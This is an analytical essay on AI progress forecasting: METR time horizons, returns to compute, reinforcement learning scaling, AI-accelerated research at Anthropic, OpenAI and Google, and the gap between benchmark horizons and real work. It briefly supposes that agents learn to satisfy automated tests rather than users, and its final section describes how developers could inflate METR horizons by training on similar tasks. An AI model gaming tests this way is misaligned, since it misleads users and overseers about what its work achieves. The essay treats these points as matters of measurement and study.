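| Rise in horizon | Doublings | Ability needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds to 2 minutes | 2 | 2 units | 12 months |
| 2 minutes to 30 minutes | 3.9 | 0.4 units | 2 months |
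| 30 minutes to 8 hours | 4 | 4 units | 24 months |

Doublings above 30 minutes take six months each, but a straight line from 2 minutes to 8 hours gives an average of 3.3 months per doubling. Extending that line would forecast growth almost twice as fast as the six-month rate. Only the relation between ability and task length changed between the first two rows, but comparing them would suggest that progress had suddenly become easier.

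METR's published trend is less distorted than this example. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each leading model's ability directly, and the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's straight line uses a model's results on tasks of every length, so a flat stretch in the middle has little effect on the model's overall position. In effect, METR's figures are closer to ability scores expressed in minutes than to the horizons that a more accurate curve would give.

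The bend can't explain most of the faster growth in METR's figures since 2024, because the ability scores rise in nearly the same way. It does mean that the earlier elasticities describe how ability has risen with compute, on a scale where equal steps multiply the odds of success by equal factors. Ability may be a better measure of progress for judging recalcitrance. But working out how much longer a task an AI model can now do requires the curved relation, particularly for the models of 2023 and 2024, whose horizons were mostly in the flat range.

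The bend also doesn't support the superexponential argument, which predicts that difficulty will flatten at a different point, for tasks of weeks or months. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises roughly linearly among METR's longer tasks. These tasks only go up to about 30 hours, and the human times for most of the longest ones are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the same line should continue through longer tasks, where the curve could become unusually flat or steep.

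## Why horizons have grown faster since 2024

On METR's revised tasks, time horizons have doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. In Bostrom's terms, improvement speeds up when optimization power (the effort put into improving a system) rises, when recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it) falls, or both. We can't tell which of these happened from the chart of horizons against release dates, because it doesn't show the effort behind each model.

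Several changes may have contributed to the faster growth. AI companies expanded reinforcement learning from 2024, AI systems began to do a noticeable part of the companies' research in late 2025 or 2026, and OpenAI's pretraining improved sharply from early 2026. The changes in 2026 cannot explain why growth was already faster in 2024. Greater use of run-time compute may also have contributed, and each doubling of the time horizon may be inherently easier than the last.

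### Reinforcement learning as a one-time gain

In reinforcement learning, models practice on problems such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. METR's tasks are much more like these problems than like the text prediction of pretraining, so compute used for reinforcement learning may increase the horizon more than the same amount of compute used for pretraining.

Companies at first used very little compute for reinforcement learning, so they could increase it much faster than their total training compute until it made up a large share of the total. In the hypothetical example below, total training compute grows fivefold each year, and reinforcement learning's share rises from 1% to 50%.

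| Year | Training compute (units) | Share for reinforcement learning | Compute for reinforcement learning | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 1 | |
| 2 | 500 | 5% | 25 | 25 times |
| 3 | 2,500 | 25% | 625 | 25 times |
| 4 | 12,500 | 50% | 6,250 | 10 times |
| 5 | 62,500 | 50% | 31,250 | 5 times |

Once reinforcement learning's share of total compute stops rising, the compute used for it can grow only as fast as the total. If horizons depend mainly on reinforcement learning, they grow unusually fast for a few years and then slow down, even though total compute grows steadily.

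When METR released its revised suite, one forecaster used this argument to predict that horizons would go back to doubling every seven months by about the end of 2026. Two years at a doubling time of 3.5 months gives almost seven doublings, compared with about three and a half at the old pace. Horizons would then be about ten times as long as under the old trend, a two-year lead that would stop growing. Another forecaster expected a lead of less than a year, because xAI had already used almost as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for Grok 4 in 2025.

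In 2025, Kwa and colleagues had also considered that training models to act as agents might be a one-time boost from easy improvements, after which growth would slow. On balance, they thought such training was more likely to keep horizons growing faster than they had between 2019 and 2024.

If the gain was temporary, recalcitrance fell for a while and then rose again. The elasticity of horizon with respect to training compute, about 1.44 on the 109-day trend, would return to about 0.80, and each further doubling of the horizon would take 2.4 times as much compute instead of 1.6. Whether recalcitrance fell at all depends on how we count effort. In the example, compute for reinforcement learning grows 25-fold a year at first, while horizons since 2024 have grown 10- to 17-fold a year. If we count only that compute, each added hour of horizon took more effort than before.

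Comparing models with the same pretraining loss gives good evidence that something other than pretraining drove the growth of 2024 and 2025. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Faisal (2026) lists the figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

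| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 eleven months later, and o3 scored 22 points higher with barely any change in loss. GPT-4.5 had much better pretraining but did not reason at length before answering, and it scored only 10 points above GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, and they scored 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Some of the gain must also come from o3 reasoning for longer, but the two effects are hard to separate because reinforcement learning taught o3 to do this well.

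Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four metrics and found none in one of them, WeirdML V2, where models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of setting, which would support the view that reinforcement learning sped up progress elsewhere. But the five-attempt limit also leaves less room for extra run-time compute, so greater use of run-time compute could also explain why progress sped up elsewhere and not on WeirdML V2.

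It is less clear whether the gain is over. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, thinks reinforcement learning now takes up so much of training compute that its share may be impossible to double again. If so, growth should already be slowing. METR's chart can't confirm this, because its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The ECI has a longer range, and nostalgebraist finds that OpenAI's scores on it have risen along a roughly straight line since their pace doubled in 2024. This is evidence that the gain has not yet run out, unless another source of growth replaced it as it faded.

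### OpenAI's leap in pretraining

Better pretraining is one possible explanation for the faster growth. In OpenAI's data, loss is given as log-perplexity, which *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) defines as the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. A loss of 0.90 therefore means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^−0.90, or about 41%.

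Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that the loss on OpenAI's code began falling about seven times faster in February 2026, at 0.156 a year instead of 0.022. This means the typical probability of the correct token now rises by about 17% a year in relative terms, up from about 2%. The speedup could be anywhere from about fourfold to tenfold, depending on where one draws the lines, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's analysis.

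*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 on this measure, although it came out almost three years later. The large improvement began with GPT-5.3. Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining. Pretraining can therefore help explain why progress stayed fast in 2026 but not why it sped up, at least at OpenAI.

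The shape of the curve could be partly an artifact. Ord has raised this worry, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI acknowledges that the set of code it tested on is small. It also changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. A tokenizer that produces longer tokens makes each one harder to predict, so an equally good model gets a higher loss. An uncorrected change of this kind would hide some of the progress between those two models and make the later fall look more abrupt, but it would not explain the fall itself.

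The simplest explanation of the fall, from gw, is that two years of delayed research arrived together with a delayed increase in scale. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research. About five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. Outside estimates suggest the largest training runs last three to four months, so OpenAI had time to fix its problems with pretraining and then train one or more larger versions. gw doesn't claim this is definitely what happened, but treats it as the default explanation unless someone offers a better one.

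At the new rate, the loss falls by roughly 0.12 in nine months, compared with 0.04 over the two years before that. If the delay hid earlier progress and the improvement was actually spread evenly over the whole period, the loss fell by about 0.06 a year, which is less than three times the old rate rather than seven times. Researchers could then have done much of the work before 2026, and the sudden fall would be weak evidence that pretraining has become easier to improve. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, we can't tell how much of the fall came from OpenAI using larger training runs.

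Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in December 2026, is a partial check on gw's view that the sharp bend has a lot to do with OpenAI's own delays. Each company measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was nearly flat. That supports gw's view, but delays don't explain why Anthropic seems to have sped up a little without having stalled first.

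Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, both broader measures of capability, shows a matching change in early 2026. In a research note of December 5, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports, three of its researchers proposed that models also differ in how well they use a large number of output tokens. Such progress can raise benchmark scores while loss stays the same. OpenAI's models may have gained mostly in this way until 2025 and mostly from pretraining afterwards, so total capability kept rising steadily. This would also explain why the slowdown some forecasters expected from reinforcement learning has not appeared on the ECI. But the hypothesis was made to fit a known discrepancy, and nobody has yet tested it on other data.

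Anthropic also revealed that week that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Faisal describes this as far less than outsiders had assumed. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning. According to a reply there, the largest models, such as Mythos, may still have used more.

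This makes training compute a weaker measure of effort. If we count only training runs, a company that improves its models quickly without much larger runs will appear to face very low recalcitrance. It may have put the effort into experiments and research labor instead.

### AI systems as researchers

AI systems can supply some of that labor. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This increase in optimization power could speed up progress even if recalcitrance stayed the same.

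In the most detailed study of the effect, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Over eleven weeks, a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people held around fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the methods.

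The main public evidence is the AECI, whose scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. dprkay notes that a steady rise in such scores corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. If so, doubling the rate at which scores rise would halve the doubling time of horizons.

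When METR included models from all developers, growth sped up by a factor of only 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which is close to 2^0.8. Other causes would then contribute about 1.15-fold, since the two factors multiply to a total speed-up of 2. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. They responded by moving their forecasts forward, but a more skeptical reader could take the low prior probability as a reason to doubt the 80%.

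The attribution of the acceleration to AI is the weakest part of the assessment. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's employees disagreed about it. In informal polls, some put the speed-up as high as 12-fold, but METR gave these answers little weight because people had thought about them only briefly. METR also found that AI systems could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

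Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of how much the wording of such results can matter. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

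The scores could also reflect a single jump instead of a lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after. That reading is hard to defend once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. dprkay fitted a model in which scores jump at Mythos and then rise 1.63 times as fast as before, and it matches the data quite well.

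METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but a jump could still have happened because Mythos used far more compute than the models around it. dprkay suggests that Mythos may have been on the normal compute trend while the Opus models released around it were below it. That would allow a jump between models without changing the long-run growth of compute.

Hiring could also account for part of the acceleration. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers whom METR quoted mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers is growing 1.5- to 2-fold a year. But steady growth at that rate would not by itself make progress accelerate. Hiring would have to speed up, or the new researchers would have to be unusually productive.

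nostalgebraist offers a different explanation altogether. When OpenAI's pace doubled in 2024, agents were too weak to help much with research, and nobody credited them with it. Anthropic's later break may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. If AI labor had caused a further speed-up on top of that gain, the frontier should by now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't.

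The Sonnet models count somewhat against this. Between June 2024 and February 2025 they gained 10 points at almost constant loss, a rate of about 15 points a year. dprkay puts the recent AECI trend at 29 points a year, which implies roughly 15 before the acceleration. Anthropic's gains from post-training therefore already roughly matched its overall rate of progress a year before the acceleration. Anthropic could still have greatly expanded reinforcement learning in late 2025. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed at that time, but the details are redacted.

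Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and greater organizational investment.

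Less than two months later, according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said a major factor in the company's recent gains was recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors. The two statements may not conflict. AI could be contributing a great deal even if progress is no faster than before, because progress might otherwise have slowed. AI's contribution could also have grown in the weeks between the two statements. An index is stronger evidence about the pace of progress than a remark in an interview, but it can lag behind recent changes.

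### Dividing the speed-up between effort and easier progress

Davidson describes a feedback loop with three stages. A higher ECI score gives a company more research labor, because its AI systems are more useful. More labor increases total research effort, which also depends on compute. In the last stage, which recalcitrance describes, more effort raises the ECI score further.

Progress has sped up, so at least one stage must be stronger than it seemed, unless other inputs such as hiring or experimental compute also grew much faster. If AI labor explains less of the speed-up, easier progress must explain more. The table shows recalcitrance, calculated with Bostrom's formula, for METR's central estimate and the two ends of its plausible range. Each figure is a multiple of what the old trend would have given, so a figure below 1 means progress became easier.

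| Total research effort, relative to the old trend | If progress is 1.3 times as fast | If progress is 2 times as fast | If progress is 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 times | 1.15 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 times | 1.54 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 times | 2.31 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

A doubled pace means that recalcitrance halved if AI labor added nothing, did not change if AI labor doubled total effort, and rose by half if AI labor tripled it. In the last case, AI systems were putting in more and more work for each improvement. METR's guess of a 1.7-fold increase in effort from AI lies between the first two cases. It would put recalcitrance 15% below the old trend, provided that the rest of the speed-up came from easier progress and none of it from faster hiring. This is somewhat circular, because the 1.7 figure comes from METR's judgment of how much of the acceleration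 AI caused, not from a measurement of the effort AI supplied.

Google DeepMind's October report is less encouraging for anyone who expects an intelligence explosion. If the company's progress continued at the old pace while AI added substantially to its research effort, then recalcitrance rose, meaning that each further gain took more effort. The other possibility is that writing code never limited the company's research, so AI added little effort that mattered.

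Davidson concludes that the first stage, from capability to research labor, is much stronger than he had thought. Anthropic's scores rose by only about two years' worth of earlier progress, but its AI systems seem to have added far more labor than he would have expected from that. He changes his view of the last stage only a little, because he accepts that most of the acceleration came from AI. A reader who agrees with nostalgebraist should change their view of that stage more, at least for the period when reinforcement learning was growing fastest.

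The middle stage matters because extra labor may be of little use without more computers for experiments. Since training compute did not grow faster, improved methods had to produce all of the speed-up. Whitfill and colleagues' estimates attribute about 53% of past horizon growth to larger training runs and 47% to better methods. If that division also held at Anthropic, a doubled pace with unchanged growth in compute means that methods improved about 3.1 times as fast as before:

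(2 − 0.53) ÷ 0.47 = 3.1

For METR's range of 1.3 to 3, the result runs from 1.6 to 5.3. Any of these values would be hard to reconcile with the view that only experimental compute improves methods, unless Anthropic's experimental compute also began growing faster. Under Davidson's more limited conclusion, compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

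These distinctions matter for predicting what happens after AI systems take over all of the research. Davidson asks separately how soon that will be and whether progress will then keep accelerating with a fixed supply of compute. Fast progress in 2026 clearly brings the date closer, whatever caused it. It makes continued acceleration more likely only if the cause is part of the feedback loop in which AI improves AI, and can keep operating without more compute. AI labor meets both conditions as long as each improvement in AI adds enough labor to offset any rise in the difficulty of further improvements. A rising share of reinforcement learning and a backlog of delayed research don't, because both run out. Davidson thinks the evidence for continued acceleration is real but far from overwhelming, and considers the outcome uncertain.

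## Whether benchmark horizons track real work

Every estimate of returns so far measures output on METR's tasks. Agents may be much weaker at paid work, which would mean the horizons on METR's chart are too long. That alone would not make the estimated returns to compute too high, because an elasticity depends on how fast horizons grow, not on how long they are.

Suppose benchmark horizons are k times as long as horizons on real work. If k is constant, both horizons grow at the same rate, and on the 131-day trend both have an elasticity of 1.20. If k doubles every year, real horizons grow only 3.45-fold a year while benchmark horizons grow 6.9-fold, and the elasticity for real work drops to 0.77. Each added hour of real horizon would then take more effort than the last, even though each added hour of benchmark horizon takes less.

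### How METR's tasks differ from a job

A METR task comes with all the information needed to do it, and software can check the result. METR designed its tasks this way to be fair to both the agents and the people it timed. Most jobs involve other people, draw on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge, and produce results that no program can score. For example, one METR task is to make a trading tool run 30 times faster. An employee who has to speed up such a tool may first need to find out which parts of it the traders use, and why a colleague gave up on the obvious fix last year.

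Most projects that take people months require collaboration, but METR (2026) acknowledged in a January note on the limits of time horizons that none of its tasks involves a back-and-forth with a person. An employer couldn't tell from a model's three-year horizon whether it could do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or with none. The note concludes that this question has no right answer. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that most AI benchmarks have the same limitation.

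Tasks that software can check are also the easiest to use for reinforcement learning, so developers have trained agents most heavily on the kind of work that benchmarks measure. In a June progress report, METR (2026) found a similar divide inside AI companies. When progress was easy to verify, such as in rewriting an existing program or looking for security flaws, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They did much worse on problems that required strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary would do.

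### Messier tasks, stricter scoring and other fields

Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that agents did worse on the messier tasks in their collection. METR later found that agents performed substantially worse under holistic scoring, in which a reviewer judges the work as a whole, than under automatic scoring. A program can pass all its tests and still be unusable, for example because nobody else can understand the code.

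Stricter scoring shortens horizons, but it slows their growth only if the share of rejected work rises. Suppose reviewers reject a quarter of the results that pass the automatic tests, whatever the length of the task. To have half its work accepted, an agent must then pass the tests two thirds of the time, which halves its horizon on a logistic curve with β equal to 1. If reviewers reject the same share from every generation of models, the shorter horizon doubles as fast as the original. If the share rises to a third because agents have learned to satisfy tests rather than users, the horizon falls to a third of the original, and so grows more slowly than the original does.

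METR also calculated horizons in fields other than software and found similar exponential trends but very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A field with horizons 100 times shorter than software's is 6.6 doublings behind, so at 131 days per doubling it would reach today's software horizons in about 2.4 years.

These parallel trends are the best evidence that k is roughly constant. But they cover only fields where researchers could obtain success rates and human times, so they probably leave out the work that is hardest to score. Epoch AI similarly warns that the three metrics on which it found faster growth since 2024 mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can easily check the answers, and that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. If it hasn't, k has been growing since 2024,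 even if it was constant before.

### Tests of judgment

In November 2026, METR reported results on tasks that call for judgment and matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

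The second test probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a set of arguments with ratings. METR (2026) lists it among the five tasks in its September evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Rating an argument is somewhat like choosing a research direction, because both require a person to judge whether an idea is sound before any experiment can confirm it. Developers find it hard to apply reinforcement learning to such judgments because the result comes slowly or is hard to define.

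Models have nevertheless improved at designing evaluations. METR rates the designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while designs from a year ago were clearly below it. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can meet METR's minimum standard and still not be worth using. The grades show that judgment is improving, but they are too coarse to convert into a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

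OpenAI's researchers have a similarly mixed view of their agents. In interviews for a company report, they criticized the agents' research judgment and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the interviews covered. But they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce important insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

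That report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), appeared on November 18 and contains some of the most direct evidence about real work. OpenAI's researchers gave agents tasks, and OpenAI estimated how often the agents completed them without anyone stepping in. The table shows the results as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
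|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An earlier report in the series, which OpenAI published in September, explains how the company measured success from January to July. An AI agent classified the researchers' sessions, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would take. The charts leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so they favor work with checkable results, as benchmarks do, though less strongly. OpenAI also found that more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, so counting assisted successes would make agents look much more capable than they do in the table.

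The times for the tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated are also only estimates. Nobody timed a person on them, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks. If the estimates are often too high or too low, some easy tasks end up in the longer group and some hard ones in the shorter group, which makes success appear to fall more slowly with length than it does.

Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices change. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and checks rose from 20% to 60% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% without any change in the agents.

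Such a shift is plausible, because OpenAI's September report describes a notable increase in the use of agents to monitor runs. The success rates could also understate the improvement, because OpenAI found that researchers handed over higher-level work as agents improved, and a task can become harder without becoming longer. OpenAI could separate improvement in the agents from changes in the tasks by giving its March and October agents the same set of past tasks.

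The work that researchers delegate is also easier for agents than a researcher's job as a whole. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of the agents' output, so the 46% figure hardly reflects the decisions that METR's judgment tests were meant to measure.

We can estimate time horizons from the table by fitting METR's logistic curve to each month's two success rates, placing the groups at their geometric midpoints of 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The 50% horizon rises from 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every 153 days. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. Both 80% figures are far below the range of the data, and a curve of this kind always fits two points perfectly, so these numbers are only a guide.

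Even so, horizons are clearly shorter on OpenAI's internal research tasks than on METR's benchmark. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 214 minutes (about 3.6 hours) on METR's revised tasks when it came out in August 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's much stronger agents had a shorter horizon on the company's tasks. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI acknowledged the gap and that people disagree about how to interpret it.

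### Naam's critique

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the gap undermines forecasts based on METR's chart. Naam writes that benchmarks favor tasks a machine can mark as right or wrong, and so miss the messiness of real work. Naam compared 80% horizons on work inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons METR's trend would predict. METR's tasks can't reliably measure the strongest models, so Naam estimated those models' horizons from their ECI scores.

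For the same models, the estimated METR horizon was 33 times the internal horizon at OpenAI and 41 times the internal horizon at Google. The best models of September 1 had an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's figure is close to the 13 to 16 minutes from our rough calculation.

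The smaller ratios are more informative because the larger ones compare the agents that a company's researchers used with the best models anywhere. The larger ratios therefore include a factor of about four that comes from the difference in models, not from the difference between benchmarks and real work. Naam also compares internal horizons with the original AI 2027 scenario and gets ratios of 111 and 114, but these are partly due to the scenario forecasting faster growth than even benchmarks showed.

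Naam's second claim, which matters more for returns to compute, is that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict. If this continues, k is growing, and forecasts that extend the chart will get further from real work every month.

The 33-fold gap need not mean that agents are 33 times worse at real work than at benchmarks, because METR's times come from newcomers. On METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know their projects, a task OpenAI puts at 12 minutes could take one of METR's contractors 1 to 3.6 hours. The gap would then shrink to about 2-fold to 7-fold.

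### Three objections to the comparison

Naam lists three objections that critics have raised. They affect the gap and its growth differently.

One possible explanation for the gap is that the ECI is a poor way to estimate METR horizons. The best ECI scores have risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, while horizons have doubled about four times a year, so one doubling corresponds to roughly 3.4 points. An error of 7 points would change the estimated horizon fourfold. A 33-fold gap would require an error of about 17 points, which is more than a year of progress. Errors in METR's human times could add the factor of up to 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found. Together, these errors could shrink the gap considerably but are unlikely to remove it, and the comparison with GPT-5 doesn't use the ECI.

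The objection is more serious for the claim about growth. Naam compares a trend in internal data with an extrapolated benchmark trend. If horizons on METR's tasks would have grown more slowly than ECI scores suggest, the gap widened less than Naam believes.

Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, but that can't explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, which come from comparing each company's models with themselves. The similarity of the two gaps also suggests a general cause. A large lead might explain part of the fourfold difference between the two sets of ratios, and it would make data from OpenAI and Google of little use for judging the best agents.

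Anthropic could still have a smaller gap, but its published figures can't show this. Its 26% estimate counts tasks in which Claude did most of the work from a broad prompt, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The Rundown AI notes that this differs from OpenAI's measure of success. METR's heavily redacted assessment can't show a smaller gap either, because it mainly measured progress on well-specified tasks. Naam criticizes Anthropic for the redactions and asks it to release data like OpenAI's.

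The most serious objection is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in another team's system, or to implement an idea that can't work. No person could do these tasks either, but the agent's failure still counts against it. METR checks its tasks for such problems, but nobody checks a researcher's requests in advance.

Impossible tasks especially affect 80% horizons. If more than 20% of requests are impossible, even a perfect agent can't reach an 80% success rate, so its 80% horizon is zero. The table repeats the calculation from OpenAI's success rates, assuming some share of the tasks was impossible in both months, and gives horizons for the remaining tasks.

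| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon doubles every | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | 80% horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 153 days | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 570 days |
| 15% | 126 days | 17 minutes | 34 minutes | 222 days |
| 30% | 110 days | 25 minutes | 78 minutes | 131 days |

The 80% horizon hardly grew if all the tasks were possible, as Naam argues, but it grew exactly as fast as METR's trend since 2023 if 30% were impossible. Nobody has published the share of tasks that were impossible, and 30% seems high for tasks that experts chose to delegate. OpenAI has an incentive to find out, and its researchers could do so by attempting a sample of the tasks that agents failed.

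Agents may also be unreliable on short tasks because they misunderstand requests or lack context that a colleague would have. That would produce the same success rates as impossible tasks would, and be a real limit on the agents' usefulness.

### Whether the gap is constant or widening

The data firmly support a large gap in level between benchmark horizons and horizons on real work. The gap appears at two companies and at both 50% and 80% reliability, and it fits METR's own results on messy tasks and holistic scoring. If the gap is constant, real-work horizons follow the same trend after a delay, and the measured returns to compute are unchanged. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or a delay of about 22 months if horizons double every 131 days.

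The evidence for a widening gap is weaker and depends on the level of reliability. At 50% reliability, OpenAI's internal horizon doubled every 153 days, assuming every task was possible. Between March and October, the gap then grew by only 17% relative to METR's 131-day trend but doubled relative to the 89-day trend since 2024. The internal horizon grew faster than METR's trend since 2019, which has a doubling time of 196 days, so these data give no sign that progress on real work has fallen behind the long-run pace. These comparisons cover only seven months, and a change in what researchers delegated could explain much of the result.

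If training compute grew fivefold a year, a doubling time of 153 days implies an elasticity of 1.03, so each added hour of real horizon would take about as much compute as the one before. This elasticity is lower than those from METR's recent trends (1.20 since 2023 and 1.76 since 2024) but higher than the 0.80 from the long trend. At 80% reliability, it would be 0.28 if every task was possible and 0.71 if 15% were not. Someone who needs reliable work may therefore see much lower returns than the chart implies.

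Developers could also have widened the gap by training on tasks like METR's. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that the published description of HCAST explains what each task involves, so a developer could generate similar problems or buy them from a data company. Many of the tasks are in areas that developers already want to improve, such as cybersecurity and machine learning, so even without any intent to cheat, training on similar problems would make horizons on METR's chart grow faster than general ability. The post shows only that this is possible, and METR's longer and more open-ended tasks should make it harder.
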